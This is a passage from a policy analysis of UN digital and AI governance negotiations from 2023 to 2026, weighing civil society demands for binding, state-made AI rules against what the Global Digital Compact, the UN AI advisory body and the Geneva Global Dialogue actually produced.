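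*The Imperatives of Digital Governance Today* also presented Cerf's 19 August letter to the co-facilitators as backtracking, which overstates the change. In the letter, published by the Internet Governance Forum (2024), Cerf and Carol Roach, who chaired the IGF's advisory group, found "much to support" in the third revision but still worried that the UN would create parallel digital processes outside WSIS. Cerf was also writing about a different draft and as chair of the Leadership Panel, whereas he had signed the July letter in a personal capacity.

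### What governments adopted

The final text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, includes few of the Forum's main demands in full.

| Demand in 2023 | What governments adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build on the WSIS agreements | A renewed commitment to them | Met |
| Binding rules for companies | An appeal to companies to respect human rights and provide remedies | Absent |
| National control over data policy, and a share of the benefits from data | Respect for national legal frameworks, and a working group that may consider benefit-sharing | Partly met |
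| Binding AI standards and mandatory risk assessments | A scientific panel, a global dialogue and an appeal to standards bodies | Absent |
| A compulsory tax on large digital firms | Voluntary financing options and an invitation to companies to pledge money | Absent |
| Public finance for digital infrastructure | An appeal for more development assistance, alongside private and blended finance | Partly met |
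| Rejection of the equal-footing model | Multistakeholder cooperation, with participants "in their respective roles and responsibilities" | Partly met |
| A separate process for enhanced cooperation | A reaffirmation, with no new body | Partly met |

The clause on company accountability is the furthest from what the critics wanted. Governments call on technology companies to develop "industry accountability frameworks, in consultation with Governments and other stakeholders". Companies would therefore write the rules and consult governments, which reverses the critics' model. Elsewhere, governments commit to oversight and remedies for human rights abuses, but they leave the details to each state. They also recognise that inclusion in the digital economy requires "tackling existing concentrations" of market power, but agree on no measure to break up AI monopolies.

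Several provisions became weaker between June and September. The June draft would have had the Secretary-General establish a global fund for AI, but in the final text governments asked only for voluntary financing options. Negotiators also replaced planned talks on international data arrangements with the working group. The talks could have covered common standards and liability, though negotiators did add benefit-sharing to the working group's possible topics. The AI dialogue, planned as a meeting of member states, became one "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders". On that point, the draft that alarmed the technologists was closer to the critics' model than the adopted text.

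The critics gained some ground on enhanced cooperation, which the June draft left out of its section on internet governance but governments reaffirmed in the final text. The commentary on the fourth revision had already noted the wording but criticized its lack of an agenda. It also warned that large companies might claim a place in the data working group, because the Compact did not say how members would be chosen.

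Companies were kept out of the formal decision, but the Compact still set no binding rules for them. A non-binding agreement could not have done so, but governments could have used it to start negotiations on a treaty, and they did not. The drafts alone do not show whether this was because companies lobbied them or because enough governments did not want a treaty. The procedure also favoured cautious language, because any one state could reopen the text. The co-facilitators circulated the third revision under a "silence procedure", in which a text stands unless a government objects by the deadline.

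### A change of language

In 2021, the groups rejected a policy body in which companies would sit as equals. In the August 2024 statement on the third revision, the Forum asked for a "democratic, multistakeholder approach" that includes the most marginalised. The two positions are consistent if the Forum used "multistakeholder" to mean consultation before governments decide, as Singh had when defending India's committee. The Forum's rejection of equal footing in 2023 suggests that it used the word this way.

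The emphasis did change, though. The 2021 letter had sought to keep corporate interests out, while the commentary on the fourth revision asked for rules on representation and for the choice of relevant stakeholders to depend on the issue. Companies might then legitimately join talks on technical compatibility but not talks on their own taxes. This is more workable than a general exclusion, but someone has to decide which issues belong in which category. The new wording also makes the critics easier to misread, because ICANN and others use it differently. The Forum could have avoided this by stating in the same sentence that companies should have no vote.

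### The 2025 review of WSIS and the 2027 review of the Compact

The Forum raised inequality again during the twenty-year review of WSIS. In *Input from the Global Digital Justice Forum*, Sanjay (2025) spoke for the Forum and IT for Change. She said that a third of the world's population was still offline and that the computing capacity needed to develop AI was concentrated in a handful of countries, mainly the United States.

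Governments concluded the review on 17 December 2025 with the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). They made the IGF a permanent UN forum and asked the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding for it. They also welcomed the creation of the Leadership Panel, which Singh and Mueller had tried to stop.

On enhanced cooperation, governments repeated the Compact's wording and recalled the work of the second CSTD group, but created no new mechanism. They asked the IGF to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". This would give governments a place to discuss internet policy with one another, which developing countries had long requested. But it would be inside the IGF, whereas the Forum had asked for a separate mechanism that could make policy. The next overall review of WSIS is not due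 until 2035.

The critics will have an earlier opportunity in 2027, when the General Assembly holds a high-level meeting to review the Compact. Two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, will lead talks among governments on how to run the meeting. The Secretary-General will supply a progress report, and the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13* set 30 June 2026 as the deadline to begin collecting data for it. The Compact also encourages the data working group to report to the Assembly before that session opens. The group's recommendations could bring governments back to benefit-sharing, one of the few economic demands that survived the negotiations.

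## The UN's AI advisory body and Global Dialogue: the case for binding rules made by states

While governments were negotiating the Compact, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the AI advisory body) was working out what the UN should do about AI. Guterres formed it in October 2023. Like the body that the Just Net Coalition had campaigned against, it came out of the 2020 Roadmap and included company executives as well as officials and academics. It could only give advice. It published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report in September 2024.

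### Who sat on the advisory body

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, lists 39 members but not their employers. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) gives those. Five members worked for technology companies: Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, James Manyika of Google, Mira Murati of OpenAI and Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face. Including consultancies would add a sixth, Ian Bremmer, who founded Eurasia Group. Nine others worked for a national government, parliament or court.

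Companies were therefore a small minority, and none seems to have had a veto, since the members issued their final report as "a majority consensus". But Manyika was one of the two co-chairs, and a chair usually has more influence over an agenda than an ordinary member. All members served in a personal capacity, so executives did not formally represent their employers, but those employers still had an interest in the result.

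### What the groups told it

In its March 2024 response to the interim report, IT for Change called the plan for stronger international governance "an important starting point" and asked for rules with legal force. It wanted binding liability for harm caused by AI, with accountability decided by law rather than private contracts. Suppose a hospital in Nairobi buys a diagnostic system from a foreign developer, the system runs on another company's cloud service, and it misses a tumour. If contracts decide accountability, the developer can disclaim liability in its terms of sale, and the patient, who signed none of the contracts, may have nobody to sue. A liability law could assign responsibility regardless of what the contracts said.

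IT for Change also proposed applying the climate-law principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). Under it, all states share a duty, and those with more means or more responsibility for the harm do more. The group also asked for public money for computing capacity and argued that nobody should need technical expertise to take part in governing AI.

IT for Change objected to reliance on companies and voluntary norms, but the response does not criticize multistakeholder governance by name. This leaves open whether company staff may sit on an advisory body if governments make the rules.

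The advisory body did consult its critics. It invited Anita Gurumurthy to a meeting on 7 May 2024, for which she wrote about inequality between genders and regions in *Gender Critique of UN AI Advisory Body's Report* (Gurumurthy, 2024). She attended another meeting, on data, on 13 May. *Data Considerations for the UN AI Advisory Body's Report* (Gurumurthy and Ashraf, 2024), written for that meeting, proposed controls on access to shared global data to stop companies from taking it freely and claiming the results as intellectual property. Technology executives had seats on the body while IT for Change was consulted, and the critics would roughly reverse that arrangement.

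Two other groups that now belong to the Global Digital Justice Forum also responded. In *RIA provides feedback on the UN's interim report on AI governance*, Research ICT Africa wanted more attention to redress and redistribution, and strongly supported "shared and codified norms and values" adopted by UN member states. This is close to IT for Change's position.

Derechos Digitales (2024), a Latin American digital rights group, agreed that states must be free to regulate AI and that trade agreements should not limit them. But it wanted multistakeholder participation, "in terms defined by the WSIS process", in every function of a new regime, and "voice and vote" for all countries. The two requests are compatible if stakeholders take part but only countries vote, although the WSIS agreements never settled that point. Derechos Digitales was also warier of AI itself and thought international cooperation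 should not promote the technology's adoption for any purpose, whereas IT for Change wanted public money to build capacity.

### What the final report adopted

The advisory body accepted much of the critics' diagnosis. Its members wrote that compliance "often rests on voluntarism" and that nothing could justify leaving decisions concentrated in the technology sector. They examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none.

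Their remedies were milder. They recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, an exchange for AI standards, a network to build countries' capacity, a global fund, a data framework and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. None of these would bind companies. The fund came closest to IT for Change's request for public money, but in the Compact that same month, governments reduced it to voluntary financing options. The standards exchange would bring technology companies together with standards bodies, civil society and members of the scientific panel to evaluate standards and find gaps.

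The advisory body's members did not recommend creating a new international agency "currently". They thought one might become necessary if, for example, developers were about to build systems that nobody could control, or if AI began to show signs of "superintelligence". These possible thresholds do not include low pay for data workers or the market power of a few companies. A government could therefore accept the body's whole argument for an agency and still do nothing about the harms the critics prioritize.

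### The New Delhi roundtable

On 18 February 2026, the Forum, the Ada Lovelace Institute and several other partners held a roundtable alongside India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The 49 participants' listed affiliations were in civil society, research and journalism, and none were with a technology company or a government ministry.

Governments that restrict AI usually start with redlines, or prohibited uses. *AI Governance from the South* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay, 2026) reports that participants wanted to add baselines, conditions that every system must meet throughout its production. These cover labour, ecology, public accountability and the distribution of value, and breaching one is itself a redline. Even a harmless translation app would fail if its developer could not disclose the working conditions of the people who labelled its training data.

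Shobhit S. and Sanjay describe a harm that a list of banned uses would miss. After lawsuits and publicity over the treatment of content moderators in Kenya, Meta moved the work to Ghana and kept similar practices. They propose joint and several liability, under which an injured worker could claim full damages from any firm in the chain, including the company at the top.

They also complain that the emphasis on "AI safety" limits governance to technical and "often speculative" risks. The Forum, however, cited the International AI Safety Report 2026 in its submission to the UN that May as a source for rapidly growing evidence of harm. This position is better for the critics, because evidence about safety is also evidence that voluntary commitments are not enough.

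### How the proposals would work

The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), submitted on 7 May, contains the most detailed list of demands. The Forum repeated several of them in July in a joint statement with the Global South Alliance, a civil society network. CIPESA (2026), an Alliance member that works on technology policy in East and Southern Africa, published the joint statement.

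States would agree on binding minimum requirements and write them into national law. Developers of high-risk systems would have to assess the risks before release, and auditors would check the systems afterwards. The Forum wants an "independent mechanism" for this but does not specify whether it would be a UN agency or a network of national regulators. The choice affects enforcement because national authorities normally hold the power to fine a company or take its product off the market.

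**A precautionary approach.** In environmental law, precaution usually means that governments need not wait for full scientific certainty before they act against a serious threat. Combined with compulsory assessments, it could shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that a high-risk system was acceptably safe. The UN's new scientific panel gave the groups some support in July, when it reported that evidence may become clear only when it is too late to act (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). But delay also does harm, and the Forum offers no rule for weighing it. A clinic with no radiologist, for example, loses more by waiting a year for a diagnostic tool than a hospital with ten.

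The proposal for **a moratorium on high-risk systems** comes from the UN human rights office. States would ban applications that cannot be used in line with human rights law, and suspend the sale and use of other high-risk systems until adequate safeguards existed. The July statement's examples are remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons. Governments buy or operate most of these, so a moratorium would restrict governments at least as much as sellers.

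Governments have been negotiating a treaty on transnational corporations at the UN Human Rights Council for more than a decade. It is meant to hold global businesses accountable for human rights violations and environmental damage in their supply chains. The Forum and the Alliance want governments to adopt it quickly and adapt it to AI. If the countries involved ratified the treaty and it worked as intended, a company could no longer escape a claim by moving the work from one to another.

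The Forum wants a "CERN for AI", a network of AI research centres with a central hub, funded by international public finance. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, pools its members' money, staff and equipment. The AI network would give computing power to researchers and innovators from developing countries. The advisory body had mentioned the same model but warned that AI needs a more distributed approach than physics, and the Forum's design allows for this. Neither the submission nor the statement includes a cost estimate. The network would probably have to buy its chips from the suppliers whose dominance the groups criticise.

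CBDR would determine who pays. According to the July statement, a handful of US and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. The scientific panel's figures also show concentration, but by country rather than by company. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. These shares suggest that China would be the second-largest contributor if payments were based on computing power. China has long insisted on being treated as a developing country in climate talks and would have reason to resist such an arrangement.

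The Forum also asked for the meeting to have an advisory group like the IGF's, through which all stakeholders could "weigh in on the key outcomes", and for at least half of the speaking time to go to non-governmental participants. It did not exclude companies from either. In 2021 the groups had accepted companies on the IGF's advisory group because it only planned meetings. The Forum's request goes further, since it would give companies a say over outcomes. The Forum also wanted the UN to carry out its advisory body's plan for a standards exchange, with more attention to the South, even though companies would sit on the exchange. These positions are defensible because neither the advisory group nor the exchange would make law, but they are hard to reconcile with the 2021 prediction that recommendations would become norms whatever a body's formal powers.

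### The objections

AI companies hold much of the knowledge that regulators need. The Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table* (2026) argues for using this knowledge without letting economic power determine who has influence. It proposes defining in advance why a firm takes part, how officials use its input and what the firm must answer for. In the paper's survey of 32 private-sector actors, the largest group of respondents thought that stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes for both their own organisations and the public. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but the responses suggest that some companies would accept binding rules.

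The groups' proposals answer this indirectly. Compulsory assessments and audits would make companies hand over information that they now share by choice, just as a court can demand documents from a defendant without letting the defendant judge the case. But states would need staff who can understand that information. Derechos Digitales noted in 2024 that countries differ widely in their capacity to regulate and supervise AI, and neither the May submission nor the July statement explains how poorer states would recruit the staff.

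The United States and China are a harder problem because either can refuse to join. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary early government access to the most advanced models and ruled out compulsory licensing. China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it. As an organisation of governments, it is closer in form to what the critics want than a body that seats chief executives, but China would lead it, and the critics also accuse Chinese companies of dominating AI.

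The groups did not answer this objection in the May submission or the July statement. The Forum's 2023 demand that states admit only foreign AI providers that meet their rules is a partial answer. The advisory body described a precedent in civil aviation, where governments enforce international safety standards for aircraft by restricting access to their markets. This works well for airlines, which have to land in other countries. An AI company can more easily give up a small market, so small states would have to act together. Even a large bloc can hesitate, as the EU did this year when it postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

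Rich countries can also obstruct a proposal while staying in the negotiations. Shobhit S. and Sanjay write that South Africa tried to bring labour and mineral extraction into AI governance during its G20 presidency, and that objections from advanced economies led to a weaker text. Companies may have encouraged those objections, but governments raised them in an intergovernmental forum.

Non-binding rules can also be effective. The advisory body pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty, but its members review one another, and countries and companies that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. This example counts against the critics' insistence on binding law but lends support to their claim that governments should be in charge, because the task force's members are governments and regional organisations.

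Many states might use new powers over AI against their own citizens, a risk the groups do address. The New Delhi participants wanted to prohibit mass surveillance, including facial recognition and predictive policing, and to put other police uses of AI under independent oversight. The Forum wants the Human Rights Council and the UN's treaty bodies to monitor AI after deployment, but those bodies mostly cannot force a state to change its conduct. Governments could also abuse some of the proposed redlines. One would forbid algorithms that "systematically amplify misinformation", and a government that decided for itself what counts as misinformation could use it to silence opponents. The Forum's appeals to full national sovereignty would make outside supervision even harder.

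The groups ask governments to adopt the treaty on corporations "without delay" but do not explain how to overcome the resistance that has kept it unfinished. Adding AI to the negotiations could prolong them.

### What the Geneva meeting produced

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which governments had promised in the Compact, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tanner and colleagues report that Guterres opened the session by calling for a global system to govern AI and renewing his appeal for controls on autonomous weapons. The preparations had drawn over 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Southern governments may be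 less interested in the rules the Forum wants than in the computing power it is also asking for.

The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw "emerging convergence": AI's promise and its wider effects, unequal capacity between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation with multistakeholder engagement. Binding standards, a moratorium and CBDR are not among them. Business groups had made similar requests on capacity, stressing infrastructure, skills and access to data in ICC's *Joint business statement calls for enabling policy frameworks to accelerate inclusive AI* (2026). But governments had themselves ranked capacity first, so the overlap is weak evidence of corporate influence.

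Five civil society coalitions, including the Forum and the Alliance, published a joint assessment on 31 July. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they called the meeting "an important start" but found that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented, attention to human rights was uneven, and governments and other participants had few chances to engage directly. They asked for binding accountability standards, a precautionary approach and a list of prohibited uses. They also included the G7's voluntary Hiroshima process among the frameworks on which governments should converge. The Forum had rejected voluntary commitments in May, so this looks like a concession it made to reach a joint text.

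The complaint about direct engagement also shows that the Forum's allies do not want companies excluded. A coalition that included APC and two of the Forum's members, Derechos Digitales and Data Privacy Brasil, had asked in its submission for a "truly multistakeholder approach" in both the Dialogue's functioning and its outcomes (Global Partners Digital (2026)).

There is more support for the critics' original worry in the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good Global Commission, which held its first meeting in Geneva that same week, on 8 July. The Forum's allies had protested against its membership. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, as well as Manyika of Google. The commission's stated priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, not to regulate AI, but the commission gives these companies regular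 access to the leaders who could regulate them.

The Dialogue will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and Tanner and colleagues note that it has no mandate to meet after that. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the next co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas. The center warns that universal membership, which gives the process its legitimacy, makes agreement harder. It expects the months between the two sessions to determine whether broad participation leads to a common political understanding.
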